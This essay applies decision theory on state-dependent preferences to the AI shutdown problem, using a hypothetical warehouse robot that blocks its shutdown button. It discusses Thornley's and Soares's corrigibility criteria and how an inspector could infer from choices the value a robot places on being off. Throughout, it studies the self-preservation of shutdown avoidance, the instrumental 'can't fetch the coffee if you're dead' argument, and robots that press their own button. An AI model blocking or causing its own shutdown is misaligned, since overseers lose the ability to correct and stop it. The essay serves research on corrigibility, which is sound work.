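# Can an AI system's preferences depend on its own circumstances, such as being shut down?

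## What it means for a preference to depend on the agent's own state

Preferences are *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome varies with the condition of the world or of the chooser. A good dinner, for example, is worth less to someone with flu. Baccelli (2015) points out in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* that insurance economists commonly let the value of money vary with the health of the person who holds it. Most of decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, assumes that a result is worth the same to the chooser whichever way the uncertainty turns out, but this is often untrue in ordinary life.

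An artificial agent can be running or shut down, an unusual feature of its own state. Its designers may want it to assign a value to shutdown itself, so that it does not resist being switched off. They can in principle choose any value. It is harder to tell whether that value amounts to a preference, in the sense that a person prefers health to illness, or is only a bonus that produces a behaviour. Asking this question precisely requires some formal tools.

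### A robot and its button

Suppose a warehouse robot has ten parcels to sort by the end of its shift. If it keeps running, it finishes the job, which is worth 10. If it shuts down first, the parcels stay where they are, which is worth 0. The staff have a shutdown button, and the robot has three options. It can leave the button alone (Leave), in which case the staff will press it with probability 0.5. It can block the way to the button (Prevent), which cuts the probability to 0.1. Or it can press the button itself (Cause). The set-up and the names of the options come from the philosopher Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), and the numbers are added here.

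Each option is an *act*. A *state* is a condition of the world that bears on the result of an act, and here there are two, "running" and "shut down". (Researchers in reinforcement learning use the same word for the condition of the environment at one moment, which is a different thing.) The *outcome* is whatever results from an act in a given state: ten parcels sorted, or none. The probabilities stand for the agent's own confidence in each state. A *utility function* u assigns numbers to outcomes, and the *expected utility* of an act f is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

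EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s))

The formula multiplies the probability of each state s by the utility of the outcome that f gives in s, then adds up the results. An agent with this utility function prefers the act with the higher total, but it need not calculate that total or want anything in the way a person does. Thornley lets readers take "wants" as short for "acts like it wants", and that meaning is enough for everything below.

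| Act | Probability of a press | Utility if running | Utility if shut down | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Press the button | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

So the robot blocks the button. But the table violates one of the conditions for a well-formed decision problem listed in the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*: the agent must not believe it can causally influence which state obtains. The robot can influence whether the button is pressed, and that influence is the only thing that separates the three acts. If the probability of a press were 0.5 whatever the robot did, every row would score 5 and the robot would have no reason to interfere with the button.

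The same entry shows what goes wrong when someone ignores an agent's influence over the state. A man at a party has to drive home. Drinking makes a crash more likely, but if he ignores this, drinking looks like the better act, because it is better for him than abstaining whether or not he crashes. The solution is to let the probability of each state depend on the act, writing p_f(s) instead of p(s). *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) sets out this version and suggests that the economist Jacques Drèze may have been the first to connect it with what economists call moral hazard.

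### Level, scale and order

Up to this point the robot's preferences are of the ordinary, state-independent kind. The 10 belongs to the sorted parcels, and running matters only because a stopped robot sorts nothing. State-dependence can show itself only when the same outcome is possible in both states. So add a human colleague who may take over some of the parcels after a shutdown. Are three sorted parcels worth as much to the robot when it is off as when it is running? If they are not, each state needs a utility function of its own:

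EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u_s(f(s))

Only the subscript on u differs. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, the economists Karni and Schmeidler (1980) describe this change as assigning a utility to each pair of a prize and a state, so the same prize can have different utilities in different states.

The simplest way for the numbers to differ is by a constant. Suppose a woman owns her grandmother's ring, which has no market value, and its theft would leave her worse off by the same amount however much money she had. This is *level dependence*. She gains nothing by insuring the ring, since an extra hundred pounds would do her no more good after a theft than before, but she may well pay for a better lock. Karni and Schmeidler give the general result: adding a constant to every value within one state never changes the ranking of acts, provided the acts don't change the chance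 of each state. Insurance meets that condition, but the lock doesn't, because it makes theft less likely. For the robot, level dependence could mean adding 3 units to every value in the shut-down state, however many parcels anyone sorts. Leaving the button alone then scores 6.5 and blocking it 9.3, so the advantage of blocking falls from 4 to 2.8. If the robot could not touch the button, the 3 units would not affect what it did.

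In *scale dependence*, the agent's state multiplies the differences in value between outcomes. Baccelli discusses a case that the game theorist Robert Aumann put to Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, in which a man's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one variation, if she dies, he will enjoy everything half as much, so a sum x will be worth only x/2 to him. The economic study *Long Term Care Insurance with State-Dependent Preferences* similarly assumes that people who come to depend on care benefit less from each additional unit of everyday consumption.

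The scale of the robot's utility in the shut-down state can affect its choices even when it can't reach the button. Suppose the button is pressed with probability 0.5, and the robot can choose to label parcels for its colleague. Labelling takes time, so the robot sorts eight parcels instead of ten if it keeps running, but the colleague can sort three instead of none if the robot is shut down. With a single utility function that counts parcels equally in both states, the robot prefers labelling, which has an expected value of 5.5 rather than 5. A flat bonus for shutdown adds the same amount to both options, so the robot still labels. If parcels count for half in the shut-down state, the value of labelling drops to 4.75 and the robot no longer does it.

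Sometimes the ranking itself reverses from one state to another, which is called *order dependence*. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a football fan who prefers being in the stadium when it is sunny and watching on television when it rains. A robot could end up with preferences like this if its designers wanted a shutdown to stop all work in the bay and wrote the goal carelessly. It would prefer more sorted parcels while it is running and fewer once it is off, and before any shutdown it would give up a parcel of its own to stop the colleague from sorting three.

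Real cases may not fit neatly into one category. In another of Baccelli's variations, Mr Smith becomes more cautious after his wife's death, and a sum x is worth √x to him. He still prefers more money to less, but the differences in value between sums shrink unevenly, so no single multiplier can describe the change.

### Worth in itself, worth as a means, and news

The robot in the table blocks its shutdown button because it values sorted parcels and must be running to sort them. One way to check whether a robot also values running for its own sake is to imagine a second robot that would finish the job exactly as well. If the first robot is then indifferent to the button being pressed, running was only a means. If it would still give up sorted parcels to stay on, it values running for its own sake, and only in that case does its utility function depend on its own state.

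The same distinction applies to the button. Thornley separates an agent that leaves the button alone because blocking it would use up time and energy (resource-preserving reasons) from one that leaves it alone because it disprefers interfering in itself (terminal reasons). The two can behave identically for months, then differ when blocking the button takes little time and energy.

A press can also give the robot information. Suppose the staff mostly press the button when a parcel may contain something dangerous. A robot that knows this might conclude from a press that carrying on has an even chance of being worth −20 instead of 10. The average is −5 and shutdown is worth 0, so the robot now does better by stopping. The press has changed its beliefs without changing its utility function. One can test for this by telling the robot in advance everything the staff know, so that the press tells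 it nothing new, and seeing whether it still prefers to stop. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this distinction for spoken or written requests. A request to shut down gives the agent evidence that continuing may end badly. It also becomes part of the course of events that the agent evaluates, so an agent that cares about human wishes may disprefer ignoring a request even when it learns nothing from it.

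People easily confuse these readings, probably because the robot can end up switched off under any of them. But the readings lead to different predictions when the robot's surroundings change.

### The shutdown problem

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the press, and (3) otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nate Soares and colleagues, who posed the problem in 2015, also wanted their "corrigible" agent to refrain from deceiving its programmers, repair a broken shutdown button, and keep itself open to correction as it developed.

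The warehouse robot fails part (2) by blocking shutdown. A robot with a large enough reward for being off would also fail it, by pressing the button at the start of its shift. Part (3) is needed because a robot that does nothing is easy to switch off but useless. Thornley worries that if developers cannot make a system both useful and easy to switch off, they will settle for a useful one.

The reason to keep running is instrumental. An agent is better able to achieve many goals, not just those involving parcels, if it stays on. Thornley traces the argument to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He also proves three theorems about how widely the difficulty applies.

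Thorstad thinks people draw too much from the informal argument. Staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them taken together, since some may conflict with staying on. He is right about the logic, and the robot example shows that adding one goal can be enough to reverse the preference. If the robot also counts obstructing the staff as a loss of 6, the score for blocking the button falls from 9 to 3, below the 5 for leaving it alone. But someone has to include that penalty and make it large enough. With a hundred parcels at stake, blocking would still score 84 after the penalty, compared with 50 for leaving the button alone.

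### Three questions for any value placed on shutdown

If designers add a term to the robot's utility that applies only when it is shut down, does that term belong to a ranking of outcomes that is independent of the robot's beliefs and options? Thornley calls independence from options Option Set Independence. It requires that an agent who prefers X to Y on one menu also prefers X to Y on every other menu that contains both. *Decision Theory* describes a diner who prefers salmon to steak in what he thinks is a cheap café, then switches to steak when he learns that the kitchen also serves snails. His switch is reasonable because the snails are evidence that the restaurant is a good one. The same entry reports that physicians prescribe ibuprofen less often when an inferior drug is also available, a change that has no such justification.

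Some terms for shutdown are more like the physicians' case. In 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term that varies to keep the agent indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed, which Thornley counts as a violation of Option Set Independence. With this term, the robot would value shutting down with nothing sorted at 10 on a day when it could have sorted ten parcels and at 4 on a day when it could have sorted four, even though the outcome is the same.

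A constant term that suits a ten-parcel shift may not suit a shift of twenty. Thornley's more general example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover anything from 0 to 5 facts in either a short *trajectory* (a complete course of events, including when the agent shuts down) or a long one, and at either length it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two. Then it must prefer a long trajectory with three facts to the short one with three, because it prefers the long one with three to the long one with two. Each short trajectory can therefore tie with at most one long one, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs are ties, and the agent has a preference in at least 30. The argument assumes that the agent ranks every pair of options, and ranks them consistently. If a constant makes such an agent indifferent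 between shutting down and one result, the agent will still have a preference between shutting down and any other result.

It also matters whether the agent can plan by the term consistently over time. Thornley assumes that a useful agent looks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do after each available act and evaluating the act accordingly. Suppose a robot's utility function switches when its button is pressed, so that parcels count before the press and only a prompt shutdown counts after it. Before the press, the robot still judges every outcome by parcels, including what happens after the press. It foresees that a press would leave the parcels unsorted, so it blocks the button, which scores 9 against 5 for leaving the button alone. It did the same without the new term.

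An *ad hoc bonus* here means a term that fails questions like these and is there only to produce a behaviour. The ring owner's loss, by contrast, does not depend on her job or on which insurance policies are on offer. When she pays for the lock today, she is acting on a value she expects to still hold next year.

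## Making the agent's state part of the outcome

The simplest way to let a robot place a value on shutdown is to count its own state as part of the outcome. "Three parcels sorted, robot running" and "three parcels sorted, robot off" are then different outcomes, and the robot can value them differently, just as it can with three parcels and four. For example, if its utility function gives 3 to the first outcome and 6 to the second, it prefers to be off once three parcels are sorted.

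The usual test is a set of axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The axioms apply to preferences among lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. The agent must rank any two lotteries (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C (transitivity). If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity). And if it prefers A to B, it must still prefer A when both have the same chance of being replaced by C (independence).

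The robot satisfies the axioms. It ranks lotteries by their average utility, and averages are numbers, so it can compare any two lotteries and its preferences never form a cycle. Its preferences also satisfy independence. For example, the robot prefers three parcels sorted while it is off (utility 6) to five sorted while it is running (utility 5). If a coin toss decides whether it gets one of these or a result worth 0, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the order stays the same. The argument also works if three parcels sorted while the robot is off are worth 600, or −6. The axioms restrict how preferences fit together without limiting what they are about.

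### What Savage's theory adds

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, each lottery's probabilities are given. Savage wanted to derive probabilities from an agent's preferences among acts. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he laid down seven postulates for these preferences, P1 to P7. An agent whose preferences satisfy them behaves as if it had a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, and maximised expected utility. Of the seven, P3 and P4 restrict state-dependence.

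P3 requires the robot to rank outcomes the same way in every state it considers possible. If it prefers three parcels sorted in every state to none sorted in every state, it must also prefer three to none given that it is running, and given that it is off. Suppose a robot likes sorted parcels while it is running and dislikes them equally once it is off. If it has a two-in-three chance of staying on, three parcels in every state are worth (2/3 × 3) − (1/3 × 3) = 1 on average, which is better than none. But given that it is off, it prefers none, which violates P3.

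P4 requires that if the robot would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it must keep that preference when the prize changes. Baccelli shows how this can fail, using numbers for his cautious Mr Smith that also work for the robot. Suppose the robot gives shutdown a probability of 0.5, and gives a probability of 0.1 to its staying on and a red van arriving. To the robot, n parcels are worth n while it is running and √n once it is off. Someone offers to have 100 parcels sorted elsewhere if an event of the robot's choice occurs. Betting on the van is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 and betting on shutdown is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot picks the van. With nine parcels at stake, the van bet is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and the shutdown bet is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the robot picks shutdown.

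P3 excludes order dependence, and P4 excludes cases like Mr Smith's, where the state changes the differences in value unevenly. Level dependence and plain scale dependence satisfy both. If parcels are worth half as much once the robot is off, the bet on shutdown is worth a quarter of the prize and the bet on the van is worth a tenth, whatever the size of the prize. If shutdown carries a bonus of 3, the bonus adds 1.5 to both bets. Savage's theorem still assigns these robots a utility function that ignores their state, and in the half-value case it puts the difference in value into the probabilities instead.

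Neither postulate is very convincing as a rule of rationality. A man who becomes more cautious after his wife's death has not made a mistake. Baccelli says that P4 requires consistency in the method of measuring beliefs, and that people too readily treat this as consistency in the person being measured. He compares P3 to a rule that a group may prefer x to y only if every member does. That is far more demanding than the familiar rule that the group should prefer x to y if every member does.

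Both postulates rely on *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. P3 begins with a preference between "three parcels whatever happens" and "none whatever happens", and P4 uses preferences of this kind to establish which prize is better. Without constant acts, Savage could not rank outcomes separately from the states in which they occur, and he would have no fixed prize to move between events to compare the agent's confidence in them. He also assumes that the agent ranks every possible act, however it pairs outcomes with states. The outcome "three parcels sorted" fits these assumptions, since the robot's colleague can sort the parcels when the robot is off. Adding "robot running" to the outcome causes a problem, because the combined outcome can't happen in the shut-down state.

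### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Aumann raised this difficulty in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which Drèze printed in 1987 as an appendix to an essay on moral hazard and state-dependent preferences. Karni (2017) retells the exchange in *States of nature and the nature of states*. The man whose wife faces an operation can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He may think her chances are even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would be more or less worthless to him if she died. Aumann concluded that nothing in the example counts as a consequence, if a consequence must have the same value in every state.

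Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious. He proposed putting the state into the consequence, so that the man chooses among results like "$100 and she has survived" instead of sums of money. He accepted that this meant saying some strange things, such as that he would not mind being hanged, provided that it did no harm to his health or reputation. In Aumann's example, he said he could contemplate that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". He regarded his theory as a framework for fitting a large class of decisions, and thought that this justified some departure from common sense.

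Karni finds it farfetched that people perform such mental exercises when they decide. Baccelli objects that once every outcome includes its state, no outcome can occur in two states, so the theory can't be used to describe the same outcome having different values in different states. Insurance economists study such differences. Savage left P3 and P4 as postulates, which real preferences might violate, and the redescription removes the violations by making them impossible to describe.

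When outcomes include whether the robot is running, most of the acts in Savage's theory become impossible. Suppose there are two states, one in which the robot is running and one in which it is off, and each outcome specifies which of these holds and how many parcels are sorted, from 0 to 10. There are then 22 outcomes. Savage's theory includes every way of assigning an outcome to each state, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 acts. Only 11 × 11 = 121 of them assign each state an outcome that can occur in it. One of the other 363 might, for example, assign "ten parcels sorted and the robot is running" to the state in which the robot is off. All 22 constant acts, which assign the same outcome to both states, are impossible, and P3 and P4 depend on them.

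A designer who writes the probabilities and utilities directly into the robot can ignore the 363 impossible acts, because the robot will never face one and its preferences among the other 121 are coherent. But Savage's theory was meant for someone who has to derive the probabilities and utilities from preferences, and that person needs the robot to rank the impossible acts too.

### Theories that avoid impossible acts

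One remedy is to return to lotteries. Karni and Schmeidler ask the agent to rank lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as a 0.9 chance of "running, ten sorted" and a 0.1 chance of "off, none sorted". As Baccelli points out, none of these lotteries contradicts itself. The objection is that the agent must compare lotteries that give a state different probabilities, though it has only one opinion about how likely the state is. Mr Smith can only imagine choosing between a 0.9 and a 0.5 chance of his wife's survival, since he has no influence over the operation. The warehouse robot makes that sort of choice whenever it decides whether to block the button, so the objection is much weaker for an agent that can influence its own shutdown.

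Karni later proposed defining the states differently. He thinks the trouble in Aumann's example comes from treating the wife's death as both a state and a consequence. The robot's shutdown has the same double role. Karni instead defines a state as a list of what each available action would lead to. If the husband is sure that his wife can't survive without the operation, two states remain: either she would live with the operation and die without it, or she would die in both cases. "She lives whatever happens" then describes a treatment that would succeed even where the operation would fail. No such treatment exists, but the idea of one isn't contradictory.

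The same method works for the robot, if blocking the button never provokes a press. The numbers below are those of the original example.

| State | Probability | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Press the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff would get to the button even if the robot blocked it | 0.1 | Off | Off | Off |
| Staff would press it only if the way were clear | 0.4 | Off | Running | Off |
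| Staff would not press it | 0.5 | Running | Running | Off |

The expected utilities are still 5, 9 and 0. But the probabilities of the states no longer depend on what the robot does, so the table meets the condition that the original violated, and shutdown appears only among the outcomes. "Running whatever happens" describes a barrier the staff could never get past, which is at least conceivable. Karni concedes that such preferences are about hypothetical choices and that nobody could settle some of the bets. A patient who has surgery at one hospital never learns how the same surgery would have gone at another. Likewise, if the robot blocks the button and nobody comes, it may never learn whether anyone would have pressed it.

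Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, keep the state out of the outcome and drop P4 instead. The most important axiom they retain is P2, the sure-thing principle: if two acts give the same result in some states, the agent's choice between them must not depend on what that shared result is. With some standard conditions on ordering and continuity, this is enough to show that the agent ranks acts by a sum with one term per state:

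V(f) = Σ V_s(f(s))

Each V_s combines the probability of a state with the utility of outcomes in it, and the two can't be separated using the preferences alone. Wakker and Zank think it better to accept this. They show that an agent can still revise its preferences when it gets new information, even without separate probabilities. For finitely many states, the result goes back to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1960. His version needs at least three states in which outcomes affect the agent's preferences, so "running" and "off" would have to be split further, perhaps into busy and quiet shifts.

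The robot whose parcels lose value unevenly after shutdown now counts as coherent, but the robot that wants fewer parcels once it is off does not. This is because Wakker and Zank assume that outcomes are amounts of money and that more is better in every state. As they say, this is natural in economics, but a carelessly written goal may not satisfy it. Their formula also can't be used to detect a flat bonus for shutdown, because such a bonus doesn't change the ranking of acts.

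*Decision Theory* moves from Savage to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory does without a division into acts, states and outcomes. All three are propositions, statements that may be true or false, and an agent can attach a value to any proposition it thinks might be true. The value of an act A is an average over the ways in which it might turn out:

V(A) = Σ P(s | A) · V(A and s)

P(s | A) is the probability of s, supposing the agent does A. For the robot, the value of leaving the button alone is half the value of "I leave it alone and keep running" plus half the value of "I leave it alone and am shut down". "I am off and sorting my tenth parcel" can't be true, so it has no value and the robot never has to rank it. Constant acts are no longer needed, and the value of a parcel can depend on the robot's state in any way.

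The disadvantage is that Jeffrey's formula treats an act as evidence about the state even when the act doesn't affect the state. Suppose careful managers seldom press the shutdown button and tend to buy robots that tidy the loading bay. A robot that doesn't know who its manager is might judge shutdown less likely given that it tidies. The formula then uses that lower probability to evaluate tidying, although tidying does nothing to prevent a press. A designer who cares whether a robot interferes with its button would want to distinguish affecting the chance of a press from merely being evidence about whether one will happen.

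### If outcomes can be divided at will

Redescription seems to permit too much. Suppose a robot chooses sorting over standby, standby over being off, and being off over sorting. These choices form a circle, which transitivity is supposed to rule out. But someone can defend the robot by splitting "off" into two outcomes. The robot then ranks "off when I could have been sorting" first, followed by sorting, standby, and "off when I could have been on standby". This ranking has no circle, and the same method removes any other circle. If every difference between two situations can count as a difference in outcome, no pattern of choice is incoherent.

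The philosopher John Broome used this problem in *Weighing Goods* (1991) to attack a view that goes back to David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he describes a moderate Humean as someone who thinks that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) describes Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, so he counts it as a different outcome from staying at home when he could have gone to Rome.

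Broome offers two ways to keep people from making any pattern of choice rational by dividing outcomes more finely. His *principle of individuation* treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His *requirement of indifference* lets people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to value two outcomes equally unless some difference between them can justify a preference. Both principles depend on which preferences are justified, and Humeans think rationality can't determine that. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either give up their view or accept that any pattern of choice is rational.

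His critics mostly agree that the theory needs something more, but disagree about what. Philip Pettit thinks decision theory depends on an everyday understanding of which properties of an option move people to choose it. James Dreier thinks Maurice is rational if he really cares about how staying at home compares with the particular trip he has refused, and irrational if he never noticed that his preferences are circular. To test this, Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers "home when the alternative was Rome" to mountaineering, even though he could never act on that preference.

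Mamou objects that this test gives the wrong answer in some cases. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same circular choices because going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home even when the alternative was Rome, and so fail the test. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, and that judging the description requires a separate theory. This seems right, but it doesn't give a designer that theory.

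The objection is weaker when the division of outcomes is fixed in advance. Labelling outcomes "running" or "off" doesn't remove the circle in the robot's preferences, because its three options already differ in what the robot is doing. The earlier labels removed the circle only because they mentioned the rejected option. Armstrong's correcting term values the same shutdown differently depending on what the robot could have sorted, so it would need labels of the same kind, such as "off when ten were possible" and "off when four were possible". Broome would ask whether that difference justifies a preference.

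### Is being shut down a difference that counts?

In Aumann's example, his wife's death gives the man an obvious reason to value money differently. The robot's case is less clear. Suppose the colleague sorts three parcels while the robot stands idle in a corner, either switched on or switched off. If it is off, it uses no electricity, can't run anyone over, and may have done what the staff asked. Each of these could justify a preference. But a power cut can also turn the robot off when nobody has asked for it, and the staff may want the robot to stay on. If the electricity, the danger and the staff's wishes are the same in both cases, it is hard to find another reason to care whether the robot is on, unless being on is good or bad in itself for the robot, as health is for a person.

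By Broome's standard, there is more reason to count "off because the staff asked" as a separate outcome than to count "off" as one. A similar question is whether a robot should distinguish "running" from "running because it blocked the button". A Humean would reply that the designer needs no justification, because the robot's utility function distinguishes whatever its designer makes it distinguish, and any consistent set of numbers is acceptable.

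Even a Humean designer, though, has to accept that the robot at the start of this section will give up parcels to be switched off. It values three parcels at 3 while it is running and at 6 while it is off, so it prefers three parcels sorted while it is off to five sorted while it is running. Given the chance, it will sacrifice two parcels to be switched off, whether or not anyone wants it off. The designer should be content with this if they think shutdown is worth two parcels. If they regard this behavior as a malfunction, they never thought being off was worth the extra 3 units and added them only to stop the robot from blocking its button.

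## What choices reveal about the value of being shut down

A designer who wrote a robot's utility function can look up the value it assigns to being off. An inspector who gets the robot second-hand, or a designer who trained it instead of writing its goals by hand, has to infer that value from the robot's choices. Economists call this method *revealed preference*, and they often apply it to bets. If a woman would rather bet on rain than on sunshine for the same prize, she presumably thinks rain is more likely. But when a robot bets on its own shutdown, its choice depends both on how likely it thinks a shutdown is and on how much it cares about what happens afterwards.

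### Many beliefs fit the same choices

Suppose for now that the robot can't affect the button. Each state s adds p(s) · u(x) to an act's expected utility, where x is the outcome in that state. Pick any other probability q(s) that isn't zero. Then

p(s) · u(x) = q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x)

If we replace a state's probability p(s) with q(s) and multiply every utility in that state by p(s)/q(s), the product of probability and utility stays the same. Every act then keeps its expected utility, so two agents with quite different beliefs and values can make exactly the same choices.

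For example, robot A gives shutdown a probability of 0.1 and values parcels equally whether it is running or off. Robot B gives shutdown a probability of 0.5 but multiplies the value of parcels by 0.2 if it is off and by 1.8 if it is running. As before, both robots can either sort ten parcels themselves or label parcels for their human colleague.

| Option | Parcels if running | Parcels if off | Robot A | Robot B |
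|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort only | 10 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.5 × 18 = 9 |
| Label as well | 8 | 3 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 | 0.5 × 14.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 7.5 |

Neither robot chooses to label. Offering them more options of this kind won't help tell them apart, because for both robots a parcel always counts for 0.9 if the robot is running and 0.1 if it is shut down. Yet A thinks it will probably stay on, while B thinks it is equally likely to be shut down.

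Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that both descriptions satisfy all of Savage's postulates. This leaves so much freedom that, as Baccelli also notes, an observer could attribute the same even-chances belief to every agent who obeys the postulates, however differently those agents behave.

On Karni's view, being simpler doesn't make A's description the right one, because state-independent utility is a convention that no choice between bets can confirm or refute. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) made the point with currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities*, and Baccelli gives a version with two states. Suppose a trader is indifferent between a bet that pays a dollar if an event happens and a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way concludes that she gives the event a probability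 of 1/2. But suppose a dollar will buy one crown if the event happens and only half a crown if it doesn't. Her two bets then pay one crown and half a crown, and an observer who assumes that a crown has a constant value concludes that she gives the event a probability of 1/3. Both conclusions rest on the same indifference, which doesn't show which currency, if either, has a constant value for her.

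Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the betting approach, tried to start from an "ethically neutral" event, one that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake. Some of his successors identify such an event by offering one prize if it happens and another if it doesn't, then checking whether the agent minds swapping the two prizes. The trader passes this test, but her beliefs are still unclear. As Baccelli says, the approach relies mainly on the assumption that a neutral event exists, which amounts to assuming the problem away.

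The same ambiguity affects states that an agent seems to ignore. Suppose the robot won't give up even a hundredth of a parcel to help its colleague after a shutdown. It may be sure that nobody will ever shut it down, or it may expect a shutdown every night and attach no value to parcels sorted while it is off. In Baccelli's example, a political expert in a remote country believes a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff would matter to her afterwards. Someone who saw only her bets would conclude that she gives him no chance. The only safe inference is that an agent thinks a state is possible if it gives something up to improve the outcome in that state.

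Choices reveal more about values within a single state. By watching bets that pay out only after a shutdown, an inspector can learn that the robot prefers three parcels to one in that state, and that the step from none to three is worth three times the step from none to one. The inspector can't learn how any of this compares with a parcel sorted while the robot is running. Baccelli describes the result as an asymmetry in which choices essentially identify an agent's desires but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified. That is true of desires as most decision theorists measure them, but this measure leaves out the comparison between running and being off, which is what a designer most wants to know.

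Someone who only wants to predict the robot's choices among such bets can ignore this problem, since A and B behave identically. The problem matters when people want to use the beliefs or the values separately. Drèze gives the example of medical decisions, which people often say should combine the doctor's probabilities with the patient's utilities. That isn't possible if we know only the product of probability and utility for each person.

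### The price of blocking the button

A flat bonus for shutdown is even harder to detect than a change of scale. Suppose the robot adds c to the value of every outcome in which it is off. The difference between two acts f and g becomes

EU(f) − EU(g) = D + [p_f(off) − p_g(off)] · c

where D is the difference without the bonus. If the robot can't affect its chance of being shut down, the bracket is zero and c disappears, just as the ring's sentimental value made no difference to its owner's choice of insurance.

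Once the robot can reach the button, the bracket is no longer zero. In the original example, blocking the button reduces the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1. If being off is worth c instead of 0, leaving the button alone scores 5 + 0.5c and blocking it scores 9 + 0.1c. The most the robot would give up to block the button is the difference, 4 − 0.4c.

| Value of being off (c) | Leave the button alone | Block the button | Most it would pay to block |
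|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 10.5 | −2 |

At c = 15, the robot would pay 2 to stop someone else from blocking the button. (It would do better still to press the button itself, which is worth 15. How a designer should choose c is the subject of a later section.)

An inspector who knows the probabilities can now calculate c, which is 10 minus 2.5 times the price. If the robot pays up to 2, then c is 5. But if the robot thinks its barrier would reduce the chance of a press only from 0.5 to 0.3, its price is 0.2 × (10 − c), and a price of 2 means that c is 0. The inspector can't tell from the price alone whether the robot places some value on being off, or places none and has less faith in barriers.

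The inspector can tell the two apart by changing how much the job is worth. For a job worth V, the robot will pay at most the reduction in the chance of shutdown multiplied by (V − c). If the job is worth 20, the robot with c = 5 pays up to 6, and the one with the flimsy barrier pays up to 4. The inspector can also find c directly by lowering the job's value until the robot will no longer pay anything to block the button. The job is then worth c, however much the robot thinks the barrier helps.

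The shortcut fails if the robot cares about the act of blocking. Suppose it counts obstructing the staff as a loss of d. The most it would give up for the barrier is then 0.4 × (V − c) − d. For a ten-parcel job, this is 2.8 whether c is 3 and d is 0, or c is 0 and d is 1.2. Changing the size of the job doesn't distinguish the two cases, since the amount is 0.4V − 1.2 in both. The inspector could try a weaker barrier that reduces the chance of a press to 0.3. The robot that values being off would give up at most 1.4 for it, and the one that dislikes obstruction at most 0.8. But this test assumes that the robot dislikes both barriers equally. Drèze notes more generally that if each action has a value of its own, an observer can spread that value over the states, so choices don't determine what constant belongs to each state.

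### Why influence can reveal beliefs

Drèze concluded from cases like these that an agent's influence over the states, which decision theorists normally rule out, makes its beliefs identifiable. He wrote in 1961 that a subjective probability can be defined precisely only when the decision-maker chooses it.

The observer turned robot A into robot B by multiplying utilities by 0.2 in the shut-down state and by 1.8 in the running state, and changing the chance of shutdown from 0.1 to 0.5 to compensate. If the robot can choose between blocking the button, which gives shutdown a probability of 0.1, and leaving it alone, which gives it 0.5, the same multipliers have to work for both acts, since they describe what the robot values. For blocking, they give probabilities of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for shutdown and 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 for running. For leaving the button alone, they give shutdown a probability of 0.5/0.2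 = 2.5, which is impossible.

Other multipliers do no better. If a is the multiplier for being off and b the one for running, the new probabilities must add up to 1 for each act:

0.1/a + 0.9/b = 1 (block the button)

0.5/a + 0.5/b = 1 (leave it alone)

The only solution is a = b = 1, so the original description is the only one that fits.

Baccelli proves a general version as his Proposition 1. Each act has a *probability vector*, which lists the probability of every state under that act. Vectors are linearly independent if none is a weighted sum of the others. If there are at least as many linearly independent probability vectors as there are states, no alternative state-dependent description fits the agent's choices. The robot has two states and two such vectors, (0.1, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5), so it just meets this condition.

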